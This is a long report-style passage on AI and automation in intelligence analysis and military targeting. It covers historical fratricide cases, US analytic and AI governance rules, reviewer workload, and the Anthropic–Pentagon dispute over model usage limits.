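Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. Its crew must decide whether to believe the classification. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

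In the first case, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that this was partly because the classification criteria covered the flight paths of many such missiles around the world, and so were far broader than the threat from Iraq required. The battery also received no valid reply when it electronically asked the aircraft to identify itself, and the board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably failed.

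The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not draw on the wider air picture. The board found that the crew's training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It also concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

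This complicates the Tornado as a case of over-trust. The crew accepted a wrong identification, but they had no independent evidence against it and believed a missile was coming towards them. Telling them to be more sceptical would have helped little unless they also had another source of information or a safe way to delay.

In the second case, Patriot mistook the Navy jet for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and its operators had been trained to trust the software. This made sense for defence against heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were many friendly aircraft in the sky. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.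 If each observation had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a shootdown, two million observations would produce two shootdowns on average.

The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to support this. It also called for better identification equipment and a more complete air picture, without which extra control would have been of limited use.

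### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. About seven minutes later the ship's crew, believing the airliner was an attacking F-14 fighter, shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracks and identification signals. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation compared the system's recorded data with the crew's accounts. The data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a code associated with Iranian military aircraft.

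Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He attributed the crew's false report of a descent to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data. Once the crew had heard that an F-14 was approaching, they interpreted later information to fit that report. The military code may have been a real signal from another aircraft that an operator attributed to the airliner. After selecting the airliner, he had apparently left his identification equipment pointed at the area around Bandar Abbas, where it could have picked up a military plane on the ground.

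Vincennes is more accurately described as a case in which people misread correct data under pressure, although it is sometimes cited as one in which they rejected a machine's correct answer. The main displays did not show altitude next to each aircraft's symbol, so operators had to read the figures on a smaller screen and compare them over time. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended improving the displays when he endorsed the report.

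The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides had assessed the same aircraft as no threat to his own ship, but Vincennes still fired. The account the Pentagon released did not disclose that Vincennes was inside Iranian waters when it fired, a fact Crowe acknowledged in 1992.

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the first clear warning outside the ship came from a legal officer in the strike group. He saw blue tracks, the colour for friendly forces, on a contact that others had treated as an incoming cruise missile. As with Sides, someone outside the ship had a more accurate picture, but the ship had already fired.

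### Where each failure began

A failure can come from bad data, bad inference, weak checking or a policy that accepted the risk. Most of the six cases combine several of these, so the table separates the first error from the reasons it led to action.

| Case | First error | Why it led to action | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | Bad inference by a chatbot | Weak checking until aircraft were airborne | Four unnamed sources |
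| Minab | Bad data about a former military site | Weak checking, plus policies that sped up targeting and cut staff | Unnamed officials, satellite images and a UN report |
| Lavender | Bad inference about who was a militant | Brief checks and acceptance of a known error rate | Six officers' accounts, which the military disputes |
| Barisha | Possibly bad inference by people about a real vehicle | Unknown, because the second review is secret | A survivor and journalists, whose account the military rejects |
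| Patriot | Bad inference by software | A policy of largely automatic operation, with little time or information for checking | Official inquiries |
| Vincennes | Bad inference by people from mostly correct data | Weak checking during a battle | An official inquiry with a significant omission |

Of these cases, only Minab clearly began with bad data. A more capable language model could have summarized the wrong record better and still recommended the school as a target. Cleaner databases would not have protected the Tornado, because the radar track was real and the classification rule was wrong.

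Weak checking and policy are harder to separate. A Centcom employee who failed to question the Minab record may have made a mistake, but senior officials decided how quickly to strike and how many civilian-protection staff to keep. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that commanders are using these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. An analyst in such an operation can follow every instruction and still lack the time to find out that a naval base has become a school.

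## Working practices that help analysts catch errors

US agencies have two main sets of rules meant to keep errors out of written analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for analysis, and Directive 206 sets rules for citing sources. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the main text of both in January 2015. Neither mentions AI, so agencies have to decide how the rules apply to machine-generated claims.

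### What the US standards require

Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, free of political influence, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards on matters such as sourcing, uncertainty and logic. Later amendments required annual training for analysts and made the ombuds, who hears complaints about bias, more independent. The standards apply to every analytic product, including any text drafted by a language model.

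Suppose a language model drafts the sentence "A naval supply ship is approaching the port". It rests on the fused record from the earlier example, in which an image match, a radio report and a prior of 1 percent gave a probability of 67 percent. An analyst would have to do several things to bring the sentence up to standard:

- Describe both sources and the method that combined them, including how old the information is and whether somebody could have faked it.
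- Replace "is" with a term from the official scale, such as "likely", and explain where the doubt comes from. A level of confidence, such as "high confidence", has to go in a separate sentence.
- State the 1 percent prior as an assumption, because the conclusion depends on it, and explain what would follow if it were wrong.
- Consider alternatives, such as a commercial tanker with a similar hull.
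- Explain any change from earlier published judgements. If last week's report called the vessel a cargo ship and only the software has changed since, the reader should know that.

The new version might read: "The vessel is likely a naval supply ship. A satellite image from 06:00 and a radio intercept from 06:20 support this judgement. We assume that one in 100 ships of this size in the area is a supply ship. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the identification is very unlikely to be right." With the lower figure, the probability falls from 67 to 17 percent, which is "very unlikely" on the official scale.

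ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add an endnote whenever a judgement depends on a source. The endnote should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. For a claim about a ship's cargo, it should therefore cite the manifest, not a chatbot's summary of it. Analysts must also describe the source's quality where it affects the judgement, and flag information that is much older than the document containing it.

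ODNI strongly encourages, but does not require, a statement that sums up all the sources. It should identify the most important sources and those that meaningfully corroborate each other. In 2002, such a statement could have exposed the reliance on Curveball.

If an analyst cites something that may change or disappear, such as a web page or a chat transcript, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. When ODNI issued this rule in 2015, it presumably had conversations between people in mind, but the rule fits a chatbot's answer equally well. A reviewer would need the prompt, the model version and the documents the model retrieved, as well as the answer.

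Directive 206 covers only the types of product that each agency lists, and it defines an analytic product as one that the agency has "reviewed or validated". An NGA image report produced without human involvement may therefore fall outside it, and a live map in Maven probably does too. ODNI has since added a supplement on publicly and commercially available information, which the Federation of American Scientists dates to December 2024. Jason Barrett, the official in charge of open-source intelligence, called the supplement the first of several updates that the guidance would need, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*.

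Language models also make it easy to produce reports that only appear to meet the standards. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* describes a generated report that contains the phrase "we assess with moderate confidence" although nobody has graded the sources or weighed another explanation. A reviewer can ask a human author how she reached that level of confidence. A language model can answer the same question, but its answer may not describe how it produced the sentence.

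### How much time reviewers have

Agencies often respond to concerns about machine errors by promising human review. Twenty reviewers with eight hours to check 10,000 items would have about 58 seconds for each. If 2 percent of the items are wrong and the reviewers catch half of those, they miss 100 errors.

The reviewers could instead spend ten minutes on each item, but they would get through only 960. The table compares three ways of using the day, assuming that the reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors in the items they study closely.

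| How 20 reviewers spend the day | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Skim all 10,000 items | 100 | 100 |
| Study 960 items chosen at random | 17 | 183 |
| Study 960 items that contain 60 percent of the errors | 108 | 92 |

Carefully checking a random sample catches far fewer errors than skimming everything. Careful checking does slightly better only if the agency can predict where most of the errors are, for example among old records and weak matches, and checks those items instead. An agency might still choose to carefully check the 960 items that could lead to an attack, because an error there would do the most harm.

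A second round of review helps less than it seems to. Suppose the first round catches 100 of 200 errors. If the second round independently caught half of the rest, 50 would pass. But if 80 of the 200 cannot be detected from the screen, such as a correct ship name attached to the wrong vessel, then the first round caught 100 of the 120 detectable errors. A second round at the same rate would catch about 17 of the remaining 20, and 83 errors would still pass. To catch the 80 undetectable ones, reviewers need evidence that is not on the screen.

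### Judging first and opening the source

Hiding the software's answer at first is one way to reduce its influence. The analyst looks at the image and the intercept, writes down what she thinks the ship is and how sure she is, and only then sees the software's identification. If she changes her mind, she records why. The experiments with cadets and radiologists are weak evidence that this order helps, though they differed too much to prove it. Managers can also use the analysts' records to count how often analysts gave up a right answer and how often they rejected a good correction.

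This practice removes much of the speed that automation was meant to provide. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each item can judge 48 a day, while NGA's software makes millions of detections. The agency would have to reserve the practice for important cases and a random sample of the rest. Even then, the analyst may be looking at an image only because the software flagged it, which is already a hint. She also works from the same reports as the software, so a decoy or a false radio call could lead both to the same error.

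Opening the original source is a more direct check. The analyst follows the reference for a sentence in the draft to the fused record, and from there to the image, intercept or document. She checks that the source exists, that it supports the sentence and that it concerns the right ship. This would expose an invented citation, and it might have exposed the false report about the Chinese ship before armed personnel prepared to board.

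If tracing one claim to its source takes eight minutes, tracing all 30 claims in a brief takes four hours. An analyst with less time should start with the claims that would change the conclusion if they were false. She may also lack permission to see a source, or a foreign service may refuse access, as the German service did with Curveball.

An accurate reference is no protection against a source that is itself wrong, such as the database record behind the Minab strike.

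Reviewers also cannot open material they do not know about. In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, Daniel Suitor of Legion Intelligence, which sells AI to intelligence agencies, gives the example of an analyst who pastes only the body of a report into an AI system. He says the reviewer does not know what she left out. If the missing part contained a warning about the source, the summary could match the pasted text and still mislead.

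### Showing provenance, age and uncertainty

Analysts can check sources faster if the software shows where each fact came from. Beside the ship's name, the screen could list the original reports, with copies grouped together, and show which program linked them and with what score. Suitor wants the record to include what the AI proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* goes further and proposes making a searchable log of the analysis the main product, because finished documents normally omit the alternatives an analyst considered.

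Analysts should measure the age of a fact from when somebody last observed it, not from when somebody last edited the record. Correcting the spelling of a building's name, for example, does not confirm what the building is used for. Suppose nobody has checked the use of 150 out of 1,000 listed targets in the past year. Comparing those 150 with recent images, at ten minutes each, would take 25 hours, or five hours each for five analysts. A check like this would have had a good chance of finding the school at Minab, and the extra checks that Centcom added after the strike address the same weakness.

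The main difficulty with provenance is engineering, because every system that handles the data, including old databases and allies' systems, has to pass on the identifiers. The provenance details may also be more secret than the product itself, and Directive 206 lets agencies remove them from versions for wider distribution. A full log takes time to read, and an analyst in a hurry may not open it. Even an accurate log doesn't show whether a source lied.

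An uncertainty estimate is more useful when the analyst can see its parts, because they help show what to do next. In the earlier example, a ship's label had about a 65 percent chance of being right because it depended on a classifier, a match and a registry entry. A new image that raised the match from 80 to 95 percent would lift the total to about 77 percent. Confirming the registry entry would raise it from 85 to 99 percent and the total to about 75 percent. The image helps slightly more, but a call to the registry is probably much cheaper.

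These figures are meaningful only if somebody compares each component with known outcomes, which is difficult for rare equipment because there are few cases. The analyst also has to read three numbers instead of one. The list of components can also omit one that matters, such as the chance that the crew is broadcasting a false position, and the figures will still look complete.

### A second analyst and planted errors

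An agency can give the original reports to a second analyst who sees neither the machine's answer nor the first analyst's, and compare the two results. This at least doubles the work and produces many false alarms. Suppose the first analyst, working with the machine, gets 20 of 1,000 identifications wrong. The second works alone and is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the first. She correctly disagrees with about 18 of the 20 errors, but she also wrongly disagrees with about 98 of the 980 correct identifications. Whoever settles the disagreements must review about 116 cases, and the first answer is wrong in only about one in six of them. After a few days of siding with the machine, that person may start doing so automatically.

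The second analyst is also less independent if the machine chose which images she sees, or if an earlier program created the links in her database. She will not catch an error in a source that both analysts use. A second AI model would cost less than a second person, but the tests of correlated errors showed that models often make the same mistakes.

Managers can test how well reviewers catch errors by planting some in their queue. They change a label or a match in correct items, mix the altered items with real ones, and count how many the reviewers catch. They must remove the planted items before anybody can act on them. In a targeting system, this means using a separate copy of the queue, because a single fake target left in the live queue could get somebody killed.

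Suppose managers plant 100 errors among 10,000 real items and reviewers catch 50 of them. The catch rate is about 50 percent, give or take ten points. If the reviewers also find 100 real errors, there were probably about 200, and they missed about 100. Without the planted errors, the agency would know only that its reviewers had found 100 mistakes, and might consider that a success. Reviewing the planted items at 58 seconds each takes only about an hour and a half in total.

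The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, reviewers might catch 80 percent of them, and the agency would conclude that only 25 real errors had passed when the true number was 100. Managers also can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of. For example, an agency could have tested its analysts with a fabricated informant after 2003, but before then it might have used only mistranslations and wrong dates.

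### Explaining AI's uncertainty to decision-makers

A minister who reads the final assessment is further from the sources than any reviewer. In a 2024 study published by Britain's Alan Turing Institute, Hughes and colleagues examined how analysts should tell such readers about the limits of AI. They conducted interviews and focus groups, and ran a simulated crisis with senior officials. The officials' technical knowledge varied greatly, and they were generally more willing to trust AI to identify an event than to explain its cause.

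Hughes and colleagues recommended that:

- the office that sets standards for British intelligence assessment should agree standard terms for AI's limitations, and a threshold for when an assessment has to mention AI at all;
- assessments should be readable without technical knowledge, with details of a system's performance available on request;
- analysts, decision-makers and their staff should receive training;
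- experts should offer short, optional briefings just before a major decision that depends on AI;
- the government should set up a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in analysis.

The threshold may be the hardest of these to set. If every assessment that used machine translation carried a warning, readers would soon stop noticing them. But if analysts mentioned AI only when it produced the main conclusion, they would not disclose cases where a language model had selected the documents they read. A better test might be whether the conclusion would change if the AI's contribution were wrong.

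Offering technical details on request keeps the assessment short, but readers have to suspect a problem before they ask. Optional briefings have a similar weakness, because officials who trust AI too much are the most likely to skip them. Hughes and colleagues expect that the briefings may become unnecessary as decision-makers get used to AI. Evidence that officials could interpret the caveats correctly would be a better reason to stop the briefings than familiarity, since people tend to check a system less once they trust it. The crisis exercise did not provide this evidence, because it was meant to show how officials responded to AI-derived intelligence, and the recommendations were based on its results.

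According to the study, an analyst who refuses to use AI may miss a pattern that British standards expect her to find, because those standards require comprehensive coverage. Hughes and colleagues say the organisation that produces an assessment is responsible for evaluating the accuracy and error rates of whatever tools its analysts use.

### Stricter tradecraft or faster work

Martin, writing in the CIA's journal, describes intelligence as delegation, in which a service processes information in ways its customers cannot. This bears on how strict the rules should be because, if this is right, a policymaker cannot be expected to catch a fusion error, and somebody inside the service has to be able to explain how it reached its conclusion. An analyst who passes on a machine's answer without understanding it cannot give that explanation.

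Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* argues that analysts need to understand a system's training data, biases and ways of failing, just as they evaluate any other source. But many suppliers want to keep these details secret. An agency can partly get around this by testing the system on cases with known answers, which shows how often it fails even if the supplier never explains why.

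Some writers worry more about what fast systems do to analysts. *Judgment Under Tempo*, another essay in the journal, argues that platforms that reward speed and legibility gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. Its author, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, adds that the harm rarely appears as an immediate error. This makes the argument hard to test. An agency that counted only this month's mistakes could miss a slow loss of skill, and could not tell whether a suspected loss was real. To find out, it could have analysts work some cases without the software every year and compare their scores.

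By contrast, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without major changes the US intelligence community could become obsolete "before it knows it". He points to growing pressure to meet customers' demands. CIA director John Ratcliffe has also called for speed. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes him as saying that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist".

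In The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, one contributor calls tradecraft one of the main constraints. Software can find a correlation in seconds, but validation and approval take hours or days. Whether this delay is wasteful depends on what happens during it. Suppose a report takes six hours to approve but sits in an inbox for five and a half of them. The agency could cut the waiting without losing any checking. If analysts spend all six hours checking sources, a shorter process would let more errors through.

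The earlier opinion piece in The Cipher Brief partly agrees with both sides. Its author fears that tradecraft could become a bureaucratic performance and complains that the rules on endnotes are extremely detailed but offer little guidance on maps and dashboards. Directive 203 does apply its standards to visual material, but it does not explain how to show doubt on a map. The author proposes expanding the rules so that analysts also record their prompts and their reasons for choosing a model, and building the standards into the software. Recording prompts would take analysts little time if the software saved them automatically.

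The same piece predicts that AI will test many alternative explanations, which would greatly speed up one of the slowest parts of meeting Directive 203. But another article in the CIA's journal, *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), warns that generative models produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. If a model suggests 20 alternatives and each takes 15 minutes to rule out, the analyst has five more hours of work. If she lets the same model rule them out, she formally meets the standard without an independent check.

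The current rules are more flexible than either side's complaints suggest. Directive 203 lets analysts adapt the standards to a product's purpose and deadline. In an emergency, Directive 206 lets an agency send out a report without its full sourcing and add the rest within 30 days. This makes sense for a warning of an incoming attack, which is worthless if it arrives late. But people also act fastest on urgent reports, so a crew may board a ship before the rest of the sourcing arrives.

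## United States rules for testing, approving and recording AI in intelligence

The most detailed US rules on AI in intelligence are in ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive that the Director of National Intelligence signed that January. But the directive takes many of its safety requirements from a White House framework that President Trump rescinded in June 2026. He gave officials until 3 September to write a replacement, and they do not appear to have published one. It is therefore fairly clear what records an intelligence agency must keep about its AI, but much less clear what tests the AI must pass.

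The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires civilian agencies to follow minimum safety practices when AI could significantly affect the public, but these rules don't cover national security systems, which are broadly the government computer systems used for intelligence, codebreaking, military command or weapons. Agencies also have to list their uses of AI every year, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) exempts national security systems and everything within the intelligence community.

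### The framework that Trump rescinded

In October 2024 President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set out the detailed rules for AI in national security systems at both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

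The framework banned agencies from sending out a report based solely on AI output unless a warning made this clear to the reader. Even with a warning, using AI as the only means of producing finished intelligence counted as a "high-impact" use. Before such a use, an agency had to:

- assess the system's purpose, benefits, risks and data in writing;
- test it in a realistic setting, and not use it if the test failed to show that it worked as intended;
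- get an evaluation from somebody outside the development team, where practicable;
- train its operators and take steps against automation bias.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year at a time, but had to give written reasons and could not delegate the decision. The officer also had to tell the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. Each year, agencies had to report their high-impact uses to the adviser, while the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had to publish the number of waivers.

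Trump replaced these rules on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which must include the framework, because officials wrote it to carry out part of NSM-25. NSPM-11 still requires testing and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, but it has no rules on what a test must cover or on labelling AI-written reports.

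Those details were supposed to come later. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for these systems, had 90 days to issue a policy on how agencies govern AI. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods. The White House reviews these first and may keep some secret, so agencies could already be using tests that outsiders don't know about.

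Commentators disagree about whether NSPM-11 makes US policy on AI more or less cautious. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, cites it as one sign that the administration has become more careful. There is evidence for both views, since the memorandum ordered new test methods but cancelled the old requirements before the new ones were ready.

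### What Directive 505 still requires

Directive 505 covers AI that intelligence agencies develop, buy or use. Each agency must approve a system for its particular intended use, keep testing it for unexpected changes in performance, and audit it periodically. The agency must also enter each model in a central registry. The agency decides how often to repeat the tests, and the directive sets no maximum error rate.

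The directive's list of minimum safety practices comes from the rescinded framework. These practices may still apply because the directive adopted them as its own, or they may have lapsed when Trump rescinded the framework. The directive's own rules on audits, the registry and notices to readers do not depend on the framework. NSPM-11 directs agencies to update their policies once the new guidance arrives, which suggests that existing directives remain in force until then. ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes Directive 505, but an archive is weak evidence of current law. The agencies' public index of guidance, *AI Ethics*, lists the rescinded framework, so it is not a reliable guide to what applies.

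| Rule | AI covered | Testing before use | Who can grant a waiver | Records and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework (rescinded) | National security systems | Realistic test and risk assessment for high-impact uses | The agency's chief AI officer, for up to a year at a time | Annual inventory and a public count of waivers |
| Directive 505 (apparently in force) | Intelligence agencies' AI, with exceptions | Approval for each use, and possibly the framework's tests | Each intelligence agency | Model registry, audits and an inventory of restricted uses; waivers reported within three days |
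| NSPM-11 (in force) | AI across the national security agencies | Required, but with methods still to come | Agency heads, for its rule on suppliers only, for up to a year | Supplier waivers reported to the White House within 30 days |

Congress has also required the Director of National Intelligence, through the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2023, to set policies for how the agencies buy, build, use and share AI. These policies must follow ODNI's ethics guidance and its rules on matters such as documentation and audits, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2026). A president cannot cancel this duty with a memorandum. But the law leaves most of the policies' content to the director, who could comply with either strict or loose rules.

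### A chatbot's report under these rules

The rules that apply to an analyst's work can depend on where the analyst works. The false report about the Chinese ship came from Special Operations Command, a military command that the law does not list as an intelligence agency, so Directive 505 may not have applied. The framework probably did, because Trump had not yet rescinded it when the report circulated in spring 2026.

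If the report rested solely on the chatbot's output and carried no warning, it broke the framework's ban. Nobody has said publicly whether it carried one, though by one account officials discovered the use of AI only when they looked more closely. The analyst could also have argued that the report did not rest "solely" on AI, since the chatbot had worked from real intelligence about the cargo. If the same command sent out the same report today, it would not break any labelling rule in NSPM-11.

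An analyst at the CIA would face more requirements, because Directive 505 covers the agency. If she wanted a chatbot to draft a report on a ship's cargo, the CIA must first have approved it for that kind of work, and approval for summarising meeting notes would not be enough. The system must let her challenge or reject its findings, and must be designed so that she can meet Directives 203 and 206 on analysis and sourcing. It must also preserve the link between its inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable", but the directive does not require every prompt and answer to be saved.

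ODNI requires a notice, such as a watermark, when an analyst sends out a report that AI "produced or substantially influenced". The requirement covers more than the framework's ban did, because an analyst can't avoid it by adding a paragraph of her own. But an agency may leave the notice out for operational or security reasons, or to protect its sources and methods. The agency must also have a process for finding out who was responsible for an incorrect report and correcting the problem.

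Most of Directive 505 does not apply to free public chatbots that an agency has not modified, as long as staff use them lawfully. An analyst who pasted an intercept into one would lose this exemption, because that would put classified material on an unapproved system. The ISOO (2026) notice, from the office that oversees the classification system, gives agencies guidance on using AI with classified material. These rules protect secrets but do not ensure that answers from an approved, classified chatbot are true.

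### Different standards in different agencies

In their CNN article about the ship, Lillis and Cohen also reported a concern that agencies follow different standards for checking AI output. The rules make such differences likely because Directive 505 lets each intelligence agency set its own testing schedule and waive the minimum practices, while military commands follow the Pentagon's rules.

The Department of Homeland Security, which has its own intelligence offices, revised its AI directive so that its chief AI officer can waive any requirement in it, including bans on particular uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the reasons and cannot override the law or governmentwide policy. This waiver power is broader than the one in the 2024 framework, which let a chief AI officer waive the safety practices but not the bans.

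Different standards are sometimes justified, because a tool that translates shipping notices needs less testing than one that proposes targets. They become a problem when one agency passes a report to another. The second agency can tell from a watermark that AI helped write the report, but not whether the first agency tested the model on similar cases or waived the test. An analyst who had that information could decide whether to go back to the sources.

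### The Pentagon's case for removing barriers

In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised the opposite concern, that moving too slowly is now more dangerous than using imperfect systems. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* (2026) describes the memo as an effort to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI. His strategy treats slow security approvals, testing, contracting and hiring as obstacles, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. It also calls for the newest commercial models to reach Pentagon users within 30 days of public release.

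NSPM-11 applies similar reasoning to the intelligence agencies. It says that earlier administrations created "undue bureaucracy" and relied on single suppliers, and that America's competitors are adopting military AI with little regard for human oversight. It orders agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to their staff.

There is a reasonable case for waiving some requirements so that new AI tools arrive sooner. Much of the delay before a tool reaches a classified network comes from steps that don't check its accuracy, such as two agencies doing the same security review. Staff who have only an old model may also make mistakes that a newer one would avoid. But whether delay is more dangerous than error depends on how often the new tool is wrong in intelligence work, and an agency can find that out only by testing it. A board that can waive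 both paperwork and accuracy tests may skip the tests as well as the paperwork to save time.

### Who does the testing

Testing thoroughly enough to find rare errors takes a lot of work. Suppose one in 100 reports drafted by a chatbot contains a serious mistake. A tester who checks 50 reports has about a 60 percent chance of finding no mistakes. Checking 300 reports reduces that chance to about 5 percent. If each report takes four hours to trace to its sources, checking 300 takes 1,200 hours, or 150 working days for one person. To finish within 30 days of a model's release, an agency would need about seven people working full-time, and it would have to repeat the test for the next model.

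The Pentagon has cut the staff of the office best placed to oversee such work. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether systems work in realistic conditions, independently of the officials who buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff reduced from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader). He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The armed forces' own test organisations carry out most of the trials, but they belong to the same services that want the systems, and the smaller office can examine fewer of their results.

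The White House memorandum NSPM-11 could add some testing capacity, because it calls for a plan that includes a national security test range for AI. Building the range depends on Congress funding it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found a related weakness in April 2025, when it reported that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding investment in its Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control project or measuring the project's progress. It also recommended a better way of sharing lessons from experiments across the department. The findings were about management and did not measure the accuracy of Maven or any other fusion system. They still matter for testing, because a trial can show whether a new system is good enough only if somebody has first decided what it should achieve.

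### What a supplier can forbid

A company that sells an AI model can restrict its use in the contract and train the model to refuse certain tasks. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about who has the final say over such limits.

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract, and the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026), the Pentagon asked in September 2025 for Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. In early March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered the company's products removed from its systems within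 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department.

Neither of the two limits would have stopped the false report about the Chinese ship, because the report involved no Americans and no autonomous weapon. The surveillance limit matters more for fusion, because software that links phone records, purchases and travel data can build a track of a person much as it builds a track of a ship. It can do this for millions of people, possibly from data the government obtained lawfully.

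The Pentagon argues that a supplier's restrictions could compromise military operations. On this view, a commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will work during a mission, and elected leaders and the law should decide what the mission is. Anthropic argues that Congress wrote the supply chain law to deal with hostile foreign actors, not with a company that openly negotiates contract terms. It also says that Hegseth skipped the notice the law requires and was punishing the company for its views on AI safety.

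Two courts have reached different results, partly because Hegseth used two laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the first law, which applies to an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second, which covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse tasks fits that description whatever the company's motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) warns that the same reasoning could apply to any supplier that can push out software updates or cut off a customer who has not paid. Judge Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the law to deliberate subversion or deception.

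The courts also disagreed about retaliation. The California judge found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not the company's public statements.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the case, arguing that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, noting that it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three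 major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has other suppliers. ExecutiveGov reports that the department signed agreements with eight companies in May 2026 to put AI on its classified networks. One company's limit therefore protects the public only if its competitors insist on the same limit or Congress makes it law.

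Contracts can also help the government test what it buys. NSPM-11 tells agencies to ensure, in contracts or by other means, that no company can disable a system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This strengthens the government's position in disputes like the one with Anthropic, and it should also prevent a supplier from replacing a tested model with an untested one without the government knowing. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates that require suppliers of language models to provide information about them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). The OMB memo behind the templates requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, and it may require resellers to disclose the filters and hidden instructions they add. But the memo only encourages agencies to apply these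 rules to national security systems, which include most of those analysts use for fusion.

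## Independent overseers and the limits of their access

Under Directive 505, each US intelligence agency approves, tests and audits its own AI. Courts, parliamentary committees and independent review bodies are supposed to catch what these internal checks miss. But legislators designed most outside oversight for questions such as whether an agency may tap one person's telephone or keep one database, which are narrower than the questions fusion raises.

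### Why joined data are harder to oversee

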